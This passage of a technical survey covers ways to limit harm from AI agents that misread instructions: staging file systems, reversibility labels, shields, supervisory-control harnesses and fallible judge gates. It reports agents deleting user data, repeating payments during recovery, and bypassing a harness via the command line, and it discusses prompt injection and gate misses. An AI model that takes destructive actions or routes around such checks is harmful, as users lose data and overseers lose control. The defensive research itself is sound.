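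Sample runs also give unreliable estimates of harm when the harm is rare. If the assistant misreads one instruction in a hundred, five sample runs will contain no misreading about 95% of the time. The deployer would then see no harm and conclude that the environment needs no change. Listing the possible harmful misreadings avoids this mistake because it doesn't depend on seeing one happen.

### When the user expects a different result

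In environment shaping, the designer already knows which side effects are bad. Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan (2024), in *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, start instead from what the user expects. They compare the final state the user has in mind with the state the robot reaches. The goal-state divergence is the set of facts that are true in only one of these two states.

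In one example, a person asks a robot to water some plants under heat lamps and expects it to use a watering can. The robot uses a hose and splashes the hot lamps, which shatter and set fire to the plants. The person never forbade the hose because they didn't know the robot could use one.

A designer rarely knows exactly which plan the person has in mind. Sikes and colleagues therefore calculate the smallest and largest divergence across the plans the person might expect and the robot might follow. They then look for the set of changes that brings both below chosen limits with the least effort. If the largest divergence is zero, the final state will match the person's expectations however the robot does the job.

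This guarantee can require heavier restrictions than the situation needs. Moving the hose to the far end of the greenhouse would make the robot less likely to use it, but the robot could still fetch it, so only removing the hose satisfies the strictest limit. The measure also counts every fact equally, so a wet floor adds as much as a fire. A deployer would do better to count only the facts that matter, such as whether the production database still exists. The tests measured only computing time, with averages ranging from about 4 to 118 seconds, compared with 18 to 454 seconds for a search that tried the possible changes one after another.

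Sometimes a user's beliefs are so far from the facts that no instruction can work. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives the example of two switches, one leading to a safe state and one to an unsafe state. A user who has confused the switches will reward the agent for pressing the wrong one, and any reward that led the agent to the safe state would look wrong to the user. The paper calls a reward misspecified if at least one of the agent's best plans breaks one of the user's expectations. It proves that in some cases every reward the user would accept is misspecified.

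The database assistant could face the same problem. Suppose the engineer believes that a server called "db-old" holds the staging copy, but it holds production. The instruction "delete db-old" is unambiguous, yet an agent that followed it exactly would destroy the live data. Better wording won't help, because the engineer is sure of the name. Renaming the servers to show what each one holds would remove the cause.

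Mechergui and Sreedharan's agent questions the user instead of changing the environment. It works out which states the user probably wants to reach or avoid, looks for a plan that respects all of these wishes, and asks only about the ones that prevent such a plan. In simulated grids of up to 144 squares, it asked between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average. The minimax-regret method described earlier solved none of these problems within 30 minutes when every feature was unknown. However, the new method needs an accurate model of the user's beliefs in advance, which few deployers have.

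### What makes an action reversible?

For software agents, the most useful environment changes are often those that let somebody undo a mistake. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring a system exactly: a full record of the earlier state exists, whoever is responsible for the agent's work can write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. PocketOS met the first condition but not the second, because a copy of its database existed but only the cloud provider could restore it.

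Actions that can't be exactly undone still vary in how easily their effects can be repaired. Cancelling a mistaken booking may involve only a known fee, while restoring a colleague's access rights may depend on another department. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels describing how reversible the effects are for 536 tools that agents can use. About 62% of the tools change nothing. Of the 203 that do change something, they labelled 115 irreversible and only 31 exactly restorable. These labels are uncertain. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with help from an AI, 75 ratings matched the draft, 67 were more pessimistic and 6 were more optimistic.

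A deployer can make some actions reversible by saving the current state beforehand. The harness has to confirm that the copy exists before the agent acts, and should treat the action as irreversible if saving fails. The copy also needs protection from the agent. Git, for example, keeps its version history in an ordinary folder, which an agent can delete along with everything else. Backups are safer if a separate account makes them and the agent's account can't change or delete them.

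Restoring even a perfect copy can cause harm if it erases other people's work. In tests on small text files, Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file and then added a later edit by someone else. Restoring the saved file removed the later edit in all eight cases. Merging the versions instead removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the file unchanged for a person to sort out when they overlapped. A mistaken change to a busy database therefore becomes harder to undo the longer it goes unnoticed.

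### Staging changes before they take effect

A misreading does less harm if the agent's changes stay out of the real files until a person accepts them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) introduces YoloFS, a file system that works this way. The agent sees its changes as if they were real, but the original files stay untouched until the user commits the changes, which the agent cannot do itself. After each command, the system takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can go back if something looks wrong.

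YoloFS works like a dry run but shows more, because it runs the real command and records what it did to the files. An ordinary dry run reports what a command is supposed to do, and many commands don't offer one.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect, such as a code-checking tool that deletes source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, the original files survived in all 11. The agent noticed the damage and reversed it in 8 tasks. In the other 3, it accepted the changes, which YoloFS held for the user to review.

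Those 3 tasks are probably the better guide to misreadings. In one of them, a deployment script deleted the source folder, and the agent saw the deletion but took it for a normal part of deployment. An agent that has misunderstood "the old database" will likewise see nothing wrong, because it intended the deletion. Snapshots help an agent catch surprises, but the user has to read the list of changes to catch a confident misreading.

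Staging also seems to interfere little with ordinary work. On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and it needed the user's attention an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it. Each task involved a single operation, so longer projects might give different results. YoloFS covers only files, so a deletion request sent to a database on another company's server would take effect immediately.

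### How often does undo work?

An undo feature doesn't always bring back what the user lost. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks with a known outcome, the damage was unrecoverable in 40%, took substantial effort to repair in 29% and was easy to repair in 31%.

In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) examined public reports of people using recovery features in 38 agent products. Of 128 reports, 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure, and the rest were unclear. Only 1 of the 15 reports of rolling back an agent's changes described a full recovery. One user of the coding agent Aider undid a bad edit and lost their own unsaved work with it. Another product, Kilo Code, reversed the main agent's edits but not those of its helper agents. Most of the reports come from pages where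 users post problems, so the true success rate is probably much higher. The reports are still a good reason to test a restore before relying on it.

The earlier invented example shows how reliable undo needs to be. In it, a clean-up is worth 10, deleting production loses 1,000, and the agent misreads one task in a hundred. Suppose making deletion recoverable takes 0.1 off the value of each task, and the outage before a database is restored loses 50. If restoring always works, the average task is worth 9.3, compared with 7.9 under the broader blocking rule. If restoring works less than about 85% of the time, the blocking rule is better.

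Restoring the data doesn't correct the agent's understanding either. An agent that returns to an earlier point with no memory of the failed attempt may repeat the same misreading. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores the agent's conversation and environment together but keeps information from that attempt. Actions that reached the outside world need a separate record. As *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains, an agent that resumes from a checkpoint can repeat these actions, for example by making the same payment twice.

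### Tool inputs that prevent mistakes

Some mistakes come from how a tool interprets its input. In 27 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the agent understood the task but used a tool incorrectly. One agent tried to delete a file named "~", which the command line interprets as the user's home folder, and deleted that folder instead. A deletion tool that treats its input as a literal file name would have deleted the right file. Such a tool helps only if the agent can't use the command line instead, as agents did in many of the other reports.

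The deployer of the database assistant could design the deletion tool so that a misreading is more likely to produce an error. For example, the tool could require the agent to enter the environment, the exact database name and the number of tables it expects to delete, with no defaults. If the agent believes it is deleting 12 stale tables from staging but names a production database with 300 tables, the numbers won't match and the tool will refuse. The check adds almost no work, but it fails if the agent looked up the number in the wrong database, so it catches slips better than settled misunderstandings.

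Tools should also make retries safe. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studied what agents do after a block of their code fails partway through. In about two-thirds of the cases where recovery did harm, the agent repeated an action that had already taken effect. In the rest, it deleted the user's data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product.

A common way to prevent duplicate operations is to give each operation an identifier, so that the service can ignore a second request with the same one. In a pilot of 17 cases, this didn't detectably reduce harm when the model supplied the identifiers, because the model made up a new one when it repeated an operation. Having the harness create the identifiers would probably work better, though the harness would need a reliable way to recognise a repeated operation.

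### Harms that nobody can undo

Some effects can be offset but not reversed. *POLAR* (2026) describes an earlier system, SagaLLM, that prepares a compensating action for each step of a plan and runs these actions in reverse order if the plan fails. Hapuarachchi found nothing comparable for an agent's outside actions in any of the 38 products. A deployer who wants a way to cancel the assistant's bookings or orders will probably have to build it.

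A message cannot be taken back once somebody has read it, so Waghmare and Sufi count sending content to outsiders as irreversible even if the sender can delete the stored copy. The deployer can still hold outgoing messages for ten minutes so that the user can cancel them. This helps only if the user checks within that time, and it makes the agent a poor choice for urgent messages.

Disclosure can't be undone either. Replacing a leaked password stops people from using it again but doesn't recover anything they copied in the meantime. Staging changes doesn't help here, because reading a file doesn't change it. YoloFS instead asks the user before an agent reads sensitive locations. Where the work allows, a deployer can keep the real data out of the agent's reach. A database assistant that works on invented customer records in a staging environment can't disclose real ones, even if it misreads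 its instructions, but it may miss problems that appear only in the real records.

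## Can a shield block only the harmful actions?

If nobody can undo an action, the deployer has to stop it before it happens. Removing the tool would do that but would also prevent every legitimate use. A shield instead checks each action the agent proposes against a safety rule, given what has happened so far, and blocks or replaces any that would break the rule. Under some conditions, researchers can prove that a shield blocks no more than it has to. However, the proofs apply to a written rule and a model of the environment, so a shield prevents the harm from a misreading only if the rule and the model cover that harm.

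### From a safety rule to a set of allowed actions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied shields to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agent tries many actions before it knows what they do, so it needs protection from the start.

One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes an inlet valve and tries to use as little energy as possible. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve has to stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out. They build the shield as follows:

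1. Write the safety rule as an automaton, a diagram of states with an arrow for each thing that can happen. Here the states record how long ago the valve last moved. Anything that breaks the rule leads to an error state.
2. Write a simplified model of the environment as a second automaton. It has to include everything that could really happen, but it can leave out details that don't affect safety, such as energy use.
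3. Combine the two, so that each state pairs a valve history with a water level. For the tank, this gives 602 states.
4. Treat the result as a game in which the controller picks actions and the environment picks any outcome that the model allows. Find every state from which the controller can avoid the error state forever, whatever the environment does.
5. In each of those states, allow every action that is certain to lead to another of them, and block the rest.

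The finished shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. At 94 litres, opening the valve could fill the tank, because the valve would have to stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres.

A blocklist that checks only the current command cannot account for the command's later effects. Suppose the database assistant can start a migration job that copies a production database to a new server and then deletes the original, even if the copy is incomplete. A rule against deletion commands would let the job start. A shield built to protect the last complete copy would block the job until another complete backup existed.

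### Offering safe actions or replacing unsafe ones

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put a shield. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before each choice. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose, then substitutes a safe action if the choice is unsafe. It works even with an agent that has finished learning and doesn't know about the shield. The agent can also rank several actions, and the shield then runs the highest-ranked safe one.

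In simulations of a robot on a grid, a self-driving car, an Atari game and a water tank, shielded agents kept to the safety rules and did at least as well as unshielded ones. In most cases, they also learned faster.

Substituting a different action for a harmful one is a poor fit for an agent built on a language model. If the database assistant tries to delete the production database and the shield deletes a staging database instead, that is also a mistake. Refusing the action and returning an error is safer, but the agent may then try the same action again.

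### What minimal interference depends on

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if the model allows events after that action that would break the rule whatever the agent did next. The real environment might behave that way, since nothing observed so far rules it out. Any shield that is safe in every environment that fits the model therefore has to block the action too.

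A shield that blocks as little as possible can still block a lot if its model lacks detail. For example, if the model doesn't record which databases have backups, the shield has to treat every database as if it had none, and it will block deletions that would have been harmless.

An incorrect model is worse, because the guarantee covers only behaviour that the model includes. If deletions are recoverable in the model but permanent in practice, the shield will allow them. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for an approximate model the main downside of their approach.

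Minimal interference is also not always desirable because, like the smallest sufficient set of restrictions, it gives no protection against a misreading that nobody thought of.

### Accepting some risk

The shields described so far block any action that has even a tiny chance of leading to harm. If no action is completely safe, they may block almost everything. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, let the deployer set a threshold instead. For each action, they calculate the probability of harm if every later choice is as safe as possible. The shield allows the action if

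δ × (risk after this action) ≤ (risk after the safest action)

where δ is between 0 and 1. At 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and at 0 it blocks nothing. If the safest action carries a 1% risk and δ is 0.25, the shield allows actions with a risk of up to 4%.

A learning agent playing Pac-Man in a small maze with one ghost won 4% of its games without a shield and 84% with a shield. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, it won almost no games with or without the shield. The shield looked only ten steps ahead, so the ghosts could still surround the player.

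Jansen and colleagues suggest loosening the shield whenever the agent stops making progress. This would be dangerous when the agent has misread its instructions, because an agent that is repeatedly blocked from deleting the wrong database also appears to have stopped making progress.

The threshold applies to each action separately, so small risks can add up. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that such shields don't guarantee any limit on the total risk. It also proves that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are cases where no shield can both keep the total risk within the limit and leave alone every agent that already stays within it.

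The proof uses a small example. Suppose a coin flip sends the database assistant to server A or server B, where it can either do something harmless or destroy the data, and the company would accept a 50% chance of losing data. An assistant that is destructive on only one server stays within the limit, but one that is destructive on both will certainly lose data. When the assistant proposes the destructive action on A, the shield can't tell what it would have done on B. If the shield allows destruction on both servers, the risk can reach 100%. If it blocks destruction on either server, it interferes with an assistant that is destructive only there and was therefore within the limit.

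With a limit of zero, this conflict disappears and the guarantees of Alshiekh and colleagues hold. For other limits, Heck and colleagues offer compromises. An optimistic shield works as if the agent would have behaved as safely as possible in every situation that did not arise. It never blocks an agent that respects the limit, but the total risk can exceed that limit. A pessimistic shield works as if the agent would have behaved as badly as possible in those situations. It stays within the limit, but in their experiments it allowed only what an ordinary shield would. Heck and colleagues also build shields from logs of past behaviour, adding each logged choice to the allowed actions only if the total risk stays acceptable. These shields allow considerably more, but may need very large logs.

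*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another approach, in which the agent also chooses a safety level for each possible next state. In the coin example, the assistant would have to divide its permitted risk between the two servers in advance.

All of these methods need probabilities. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that learns them while the agent runs, but this requires the agent to explore, sometimes beyond what the shield currently allows. That may be acceptable in a simulation, but not on a production database. Deployers rarely have good estimates of how often each mistake leads to harm, so an absolute rule is usually better for the few outcomes that would be disastrous.

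### Blocking actions that cannot help

In *Safety Through Permissibility*, Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024) also block safe actions that can't be part of the best solution. They call such actions non-permissible. They assume that every unsafe action ends the task with the lowest possible reward, which makes unsafe actions non-permissible too.

The designer only has to list which actions to block in which situations, and doesn't need a model of the environment. In a driving simulation, the shield blocked steering further towards the edge once the car was more than halfway from the centre of the road. The agent learned to stay on the road in 40 attempts, while an unshielded agent struggled to learn at all. With a shield like the one Alshiekh and colleagues used, an agent often drifted close to the edge, apparently because it relied on the shield instead of learning to steer.

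Politowicz and colleagues analyse only environments in which each action has a predictable result. Their shield also checks one step at a time, so it can allow an action that makes a later accident unavoidable.

For a deployer, the bigger difficulty is that which actions can help depends on the task. As with task-based permissions, a program that infers the helpful actions from the user's instruction may misread it in the same way as the agent. It might then block work on staging and let the agent delete production. Blocking unhelpful actions is safer when the task is fixed in advance, as it is for an agent that runs the same report every night.

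### Supervisory control

The idea of a controller that forbids as little as possible is much older than shielding. Ramadge and Wonham set it out in 1987 in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, and engineers have applied it to manufacturing and automation. *A Supervisory Control Algorithm Based on Property-Directed Reachability* (Claessen, Kilhamn and colleagues, 2017) summarizes the theory. A system moves between states through events. The supervisor can prevent controllable events, such as starting a machine, but not uncontrollable ones, such as a breakdown. It must keep the system out of forbidden states and often must also be non-blocking, meaning the system can always still reach a state that counts as finished.

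The supervisor can't prevent an uncontrollable event, so it has to act earlier. In one example, an uncontrollable event can take the system from one location into a forbidden one, but only when two variables have certain values. The supervisor blocks moves into the first location only when the variables would have those values. A supervisor that meets the requirements and blocks as little as possible is called maximally permissive, or minimally restrictive.

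This division suits AI agents well because the harness can block an agent's request, but not a network failure, a reviewer's decision or the result of a command that is already running.

### Approvals that are used up

If an engineer approves one deletion and the harness records only "approved", the agent might reuse the approval for a second deletion. Gu and Zhu (2026) prevent this in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* by applying supervisory control to the harness of a language-model agent.

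They describe the agent's work as a Petri net, a diagram in which places hold marks, rather like counters on a board game. Each action removes marks from some places and adds marks to others, and it cannot happen if a mark it needs is missing. An approval adds one mark, and a deployment of new software removes one. At any time,

unspent approvals = initial approvals + approvals given − deployments made

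The number of unused approvals can't fall below zero, so there can never be more deployments than approvals. The mark that records an approval can also carry a fingerprint of the software the reviewer approved, so that the agent can't use the approval for a different version. Similarly, approval to delete one named database would not work for another.

The harness runs a request only if it passes four checks:

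- The harness can match the request to an action in the net.
- A separate validator accepts the details, such as the recipient of a message.
- The marks that the action needs are present.
- The supervisor permits the action.

Gu and Zhu designed this method mainly to defend against prompt injection. But it blocks any request that lacks approval, however the agent words it, so it also works when the agent makes an honest mistake.

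### Computing the most permissive supervisor

The supervisor is needed because an action can have all its marks and still lead to trouble later. Gu and Zhu compute it before the agent starts:

1. List every state that the net can reach, and remove the forbidden ones.
2. Remove any state from which an uncontrollable event could lead to a removed state. Repeat until nothing changes.
3. Remove any state from which the run can no longer end without passing through a removed state. A run can end with the task done, but also with the agent giving up or handing over to a person.
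4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither removes anything.
5. Permit every action that leads to a remaining state.

Repeating the steps no longer changes the result, so it is a fixed point. If the starting state remains, the supervisor is safe and non-blocking, and it permits everything that any other such supervisor would. Otherwise, no safe and non-blocking supervisor exists. While the agent runs, the harness only has to look up the current state in a table. But the number of states can grow exponentially with the size of the workflow, so the method best suits small, well-defined processes.

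Gu and Zhu apply it to an agent that releases software. The agent plans a change, runs tests and a security scan, asks for a review and starts the rollout. An incident can freeze releases at any moment, and nothing may go live during a freeze.

In this version, once a rollout has started, the deployment system finishes it and the supervisor cannot halt it. If an incident began just after the start, the release would go live during the freeze. A safe supervisor must therefore forbid every rollout. If it could halt a rollout at any point, the agent could deploy safely.

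Adding a separate "publish" action solves the problem. The rollout first prepares the release, and "publish" then makes it live. The supervisor can block that action during a freeze, so it no longer needs to block the rollout from starting. The new version has 32 reachable states, and the supervisor excludes only the two forbidden ones.

The paper is probably most useful to a deployer when a supervisor has to block a lot of good work, because the calculation can identify which uncontrollable event is responsible. Changing the system may then be better than accepting the restriction. The database assistant's migration job has the same flaw, and splitting it into separate "copy" and "delete the original" steps would remove it.

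### Four assumptions about the real system

The safety proof applies to the net. Gu and Zhu need four assumptions to extend it to the running system, and they show how the system can fail if any one of them doesn't hold.

| Assumption | How the system fails without it |
|---|---|
| The net starts in a state that matches reality. | The net starts with an approval that no person gave. |
| Each real step matches the step recorded in the net. | The harness records a request to delete the production database as a deletion in staging. |
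| Every state that the net treats as safe really is safe. | The designer forgets to forbid states in which a password has leaked. |
| Nothing bypasses the harness. | The agent contacts the deployment service directly from a command line, or nobody reports an incident to the harness. |

A sandbox can stop the agent from bypassing the harness, and the harness can hold the credentials so that the agent never has them. Outside events are harder to account for, because a sandbox cannot ensure that somebody reports an incident. Gu and Zhu suggest that the harness check the incident system directly before it allows a release.

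They consider matching requests to actions the most error-prone part. It also matters most for misreadings, because in the table's example the production database is lost even though every rule worked as written.

### When the most permissive supervisor gets in the way

In classical supervisory control, a forbidden event doesn't happen. But an agent that receives a refusal may propose the same action again or try a different one, and each attempt takes time and money. Gu and Zhu's main result is that the most permissive safe supervisor can then hinder the agent far more than a stricter one.

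Their example has a room that is safe to enter but contains a forbidden action. For the database assistant, the room could be the production system. The assistant has to clean up staging, and it can either do so directly or look at production first. Looking is harmless, so the most permissive supervisor allows it and blocks only deletions there. Suppose the assistant looks at production first with probability *a*. Once there, at each step it proposes deleting the production database with probability *b*, and otherwise finishes the job. The expected number of requests is

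1 + *a*/(1 − *b*)

A stricter supervisor doesn't let the assistant look at production. The assistant then keeps proposing actions until it chooses to clean up staging directly, which takes an average of 1/(1 − *a*) requests. The table shows the results for *a* = 0.5.

| Chance of proposing the deletion (*b*) | Requests, most permissive | Requests, stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 2 |
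| 0.90 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 51 | 2 |

As *b* approaches 1, the first number grows without limit. Gu and Zhu have in mind an agent influenced by an injected instruction, but an agent convinced that production is the "old" database could behave the same way. If the harness ends each run after 20 requests and *b* is 0.99, the assistant fails in about 41% of runs under the most permissive supervisor and about one in a million under the stricter one.

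If all requests count equally, the general rule is to refuse a safe action when it leads to a state from which the agent would need more requests to finish than it needs now. Applying the rule requires an estimate of how often the agent proposes each action. A bad estimate can't make the system unsafe, because the rule only removes actions that an already safe supervisor would allow. But it can make the agent much slower. If the agent actually proposes *a* with probability 0.99 and *b* with probability 0.01, the stricter supervisor takes 100 requests on average and the permissive one takes 2.

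In the release example, we can use the same rule to decide whether to fix the order of the tests and the scan. Suppose the agent tends to request deployment too early, but only when the tests have run and the scan has not. Requiring the scan first avoids that situation but also means refusing some harmless requests to run the tests. With Gu and Zhu's illustrative numbers, fixing the order is worthwhile if the chance of an early request is above 43/60, or about 72%. At 90%, early requests add about 4.4 refusals per run if the order is free and 1.2 if the scan must come first.

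The result has two limits in practice. Gu and Zhu assume that a refusal doesn't change what the agent proposes next, but a real agent may learn from the refusal, repeat itself or give up. They also measure the number of requests and how the run ends, but not the quality of the work. That matters here because the assistant might have learned from looking at production that a staging table was still in use. The result is still a good reason to check where an agent is refused most often, and to consider keeping it away from that part of the system.

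Gu and Zhu tested the harness with a script instead of a real model. The script sometimes followed an injected instruction to deploy, and sometimes proposed a legitimate step too early. The harness blocked every unapproved deployment. It also refused about 1.5 legitimate but early requests per run, but every task still finished. A simulated classifier that only looked for injected instructions let through unapproved deployments in about 15% of runs even when there was no attack, because an early deployment request isn't malicious. The 15% figure depends on how they wrote the script.

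### Refusals that explain what to do next

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) handles repeated refusals differently, with a shield that gives the agent alternatives to the refused action. The shield enforces procedural manuals, such as a company's rules for booking travel. One example manual requires employees to check the distance before booking, forbids flights under 500 km, and allows business class only for urgent trips when no economy seat is available.

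First, one language model translates the manual into formal rules, another writes test cases, and a third helps settle disagreements between them. Some rules concern the order of actions, and others details such as the class of a ticket. MENTOR turns the rules about order into a game much like that of Alshiekh and colleagues. At each point in the game, it marks which tools are unsafe and which would bring the task closer to completion.

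If the agent tries to book a train before checking the distance, MENTOR blocks the booking, quotes the rule and suggests checking the distance. It normally also blocks the agent from stopping before it has booked anything. MENTOR can give its advice as text. If the deployer has access to the model's internal probabilities, MENTOR can also steer the model while it writes a request, by ruling out words that lead only to unsafe tools and making helpful words more likely.

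Anand and colleagues measured how often an agent completed a task correctly, in line with the manual, in all five attempts. The table shows results for two commercial models on four sets of 43 to 57 tasks, without a shield and with MENTOR's text advice.

| Task set | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% → 77% | 64% → 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% → 63% | 58% → 72% |
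| Retail | 21% → 40% | 23% → 26% |
| Airline | 34% → 61% | 55% → 64% |

Some of the smaller gains could be due to chance, since the standard errors are about 5 to 8 points. Weaker models often gained much more. For example, Llama 3.1 went from 0% to 76% on a set of banking tasks. Three other guards that Anand and colleagues tested did less well, often because agents kept repeating blocked requests, as in Gu and Zhu's model.

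Gu and Zhu's harness, by contrast, hides the list of permitted actions from the agent, partly because an attacker could learn from it. If the main concern is an agent's honest misunderstanding, explaining a refusal seems clearly better.

Advice can also mislead an agent. MENTOR uses a language model to turn the user's request into a formal task. If that model interprets "the old database" as the production database, MENTOR may treat deleting it as an unfinished duty and remind the agent to do it. Unless another rule forbids the deletion, the shield would reinforce the misreading. Anand and colleagues also say that MENTOR isn't suitable for tasks that require talking with people, so the agent can't settle the question by asking the user. A deployer who adapts this design should at least let the agent stop and ask at any point.

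The translation of the manual may also contain mistakes. Agreement with the test cases is some evidence that the rules are right, but not proof. Results were worse when weaker models did the translating. Each manual is translated only once, so it makes sense for someone who knows the manual to check the rules before the agent starts work.

### Permitted actions on the wrong target

Suppose a rule lets the assistant delete any staging database that has a backup. The engineer wants it to delete "orders-test", but it deletes "orders-demo", which is also in staging and has a backup. Every shield described here would allow this if it enforced only that rule, because the rule doesn't depend on which database the engineer meant.

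Gu and Zhu say their supervisor doesn't judge whether the details of a permitted action are right. They leave that to the validator, which they don't analyse. Anand and colleagues do check details, but only against the manual and a language model's interpretation of the request. They also found that the evaluator of an existing test, SOP-Bench, didn't check these details and so accepted some incorrect runs. A deployer who measures a shield with a test like that would not notice wrong targets.

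This is a serious gap, because in UnderSpecBench a vague target caused more damage than any other kind of vagueness. A shield can narrow the gap if it relies on facts that don't come from the agent's interpretation. For example, it can check the company's records to see whether a server is in production, instead of accepting the agent's description. If the records are correct, this would protect a production server even when the agent confidently misidentifies it as a test copy.

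Tying each approval to one named database helps in a similar way, since the agent can't use permission for "orders-test" on "orders-demo". But if the agent asks for approval to delete "orders-demo" and the engineer agrees without noticing the name, the approval is valid and the shield will allow the deletion.

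## How much useful work does blocking cost in practice?

An agent can fail to finish a task even when a shield blocks as little as its rule allows, because after each refusal the agent has to find another way to do the work. In some experiments, blocking stopped the agent from completing more than a quarter of the tasks it would otherwise have completed, while in others it raised the number completed. The result depends mainly on how often the check is right and on whether the agent has a permitted way to finish.

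### Rules that a check can enforce exactly

A gate is a shield that can allow or block a proposed action but not replace it. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out which rules a gate can enforce perfectly, meaning that it never lets the agent break the rule or interferes with an agent that keeps it. Such a rule must meet two conditions. First, every violation must happen at a definite action, after which nothing can repair it. Second, the gate must be able to recognise that action before the agent takes it, using the agent's past actions and facts the gate can look up reliably.

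Spending limits and a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission both meet the two conditions. Ray gives the example of a rule that fails the first condition because it requires a confirmation to eventually follow every payment. When the agent proposes a payment, there is no way to tell whether the confirmation will come. Allowing the payment risks a violation, and blocking it may stop an agent that was going to confirm. Software that can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives can enforce the rule, but a gate must allow or block the payment immediately. A deployer can sometimes solve this by reversing the order. For example, the rule could require the database assistant to notify the team before a deletion instead of after it.

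The rule "Delete only the database that the user meant" fails the second condition because the gate has no record of what the user meant. A deployer can instead enforce a rule based on company records, as in the previous section, or have a judge guess what the user meant, though the judge may be wrong.

Ray also shows that simple rules are easier to check for mistakes. A deployer may want to know whether a set of rules could ever block anything, since rules that never apply probably contain an error. No program can answer this question in every case if the rules can use two counters that go up and down and can check whether each is zero. Ray describes a simpler rule language, in which counters only go up and the rules compare them with fixed limits. A program can always answer the question for rules written in this language, which can still express spending caps, rate limits and login requirements.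 For a daily limit, the rules use a new counter each day instead of resetting the old one.

### Checks that can be wrong

A fallible judge is usually another language model, which scores how likely each action is to break the rule. The gate blocks every action whose score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses (violations the gate lets through) but increases false blocks.

Ray applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result from statistics, to a single decision. For any miss rate that the deployer will accept, the judge's information determines the lowest possible false-block rate. Better information can lower that minimum. For example, a judge that can see whether a database has live connections may make fewer false blocks at the same miss rate than one that sees only the deletion command.

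The table shows the trade-off for a simulated judge with settings from Ray's paper. This judge scores a random violation above a random acceptable action about 96% of the time.

| Violations missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 0.1% | 72% |

The 96% is the judge's AUC, a common summary of accuracy. Even with that score, a deployer who wanted to miss only 1% of violations would have to block 43% of acceptable actions. Two judges with the same AUC can also block different shares of acceptable actions at the miss rate a deployer needs, so Ray recommends stating targets for both misses and false blocks, such as at most 5% and 10%.

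The chance of a miss also grows if the agent keeps trying. With a 5% miss rate and independent misses, at least one of 20 wrongful attempts gets through 64% of the time. An agent that repeats the same request would probably get the same score each time, so the risk comes more from an agent that varies its approach.

To set the threshold, a deployer needs examples of violations. Ray uses a method that guarantees an average miss rate, provided that future violations resemble the examples. With *n* examples, it cannot guarantee a rate below 1/(*n* + 1) except by blocking everything, so a 5% target needs at least 19 examples and a 1% target at least 99. Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of which were violations. Only half of those violations were available for setting the threshold, which is too few for a 5% target, so every judge blocked everything at that target. At a 10% target,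 Google's Gemma 2 9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of acceptable instructions. Most deployers won't have a hundred recorded misreadings of one kind, so they should be wary of any very low miss rate a supplier quotes.

A better judge can block far fewer acceptable calls. On a separate set of 60 tool calls, also with a 10% target, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters blocked 58% of acceptable calls, while one with 7 billion blocked 3%. But across all 23 judges, larger models were not reliably better.

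### Why tests without blocking mislead

Blocking changes what an agent does next. Ray proves that, as a result, counting what the judge would have blocked in a recording of an agent working freely can give the wrong answer.

The proof compares two agents that behave identically when nothing blocks them. In an example with invented numbers, each starts by proposing a deletion that is wrong 10% of the time. The judge cannot tell which deletions are wrong, so a gate that must prevent every wrong one has to block them all, and 90% of those blocks stop acceptable work. After the block, the first agent does something harmless. The second proposes another deletion, which is wrong half the time and must also be blocked. The expected number of false blocks is therefore 0.9 for the first agent and 1.4 for the second, but recordings made without the gate would not show this difference.

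In Ray's test on recorded banking instructions, Gemma 2 9B distinguished attacks from ordinary requests better than the small Qwen model, with an AUC of 0.92 against 0.73. But when Ray used each as a gate on a working agent, the Qwen gate cut successful attacks from 12 to 0 in 144 runs. The strictest Gemma gate cut them only to 9, while task success fell from 41% to 33%. A deployer who chose by AUC would therefore have picked the gate that stopped fewer attacks. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the Qwen gate blocked 91% of calls and the Gemma gate blocked 35%.

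### The AgentDojo reruns

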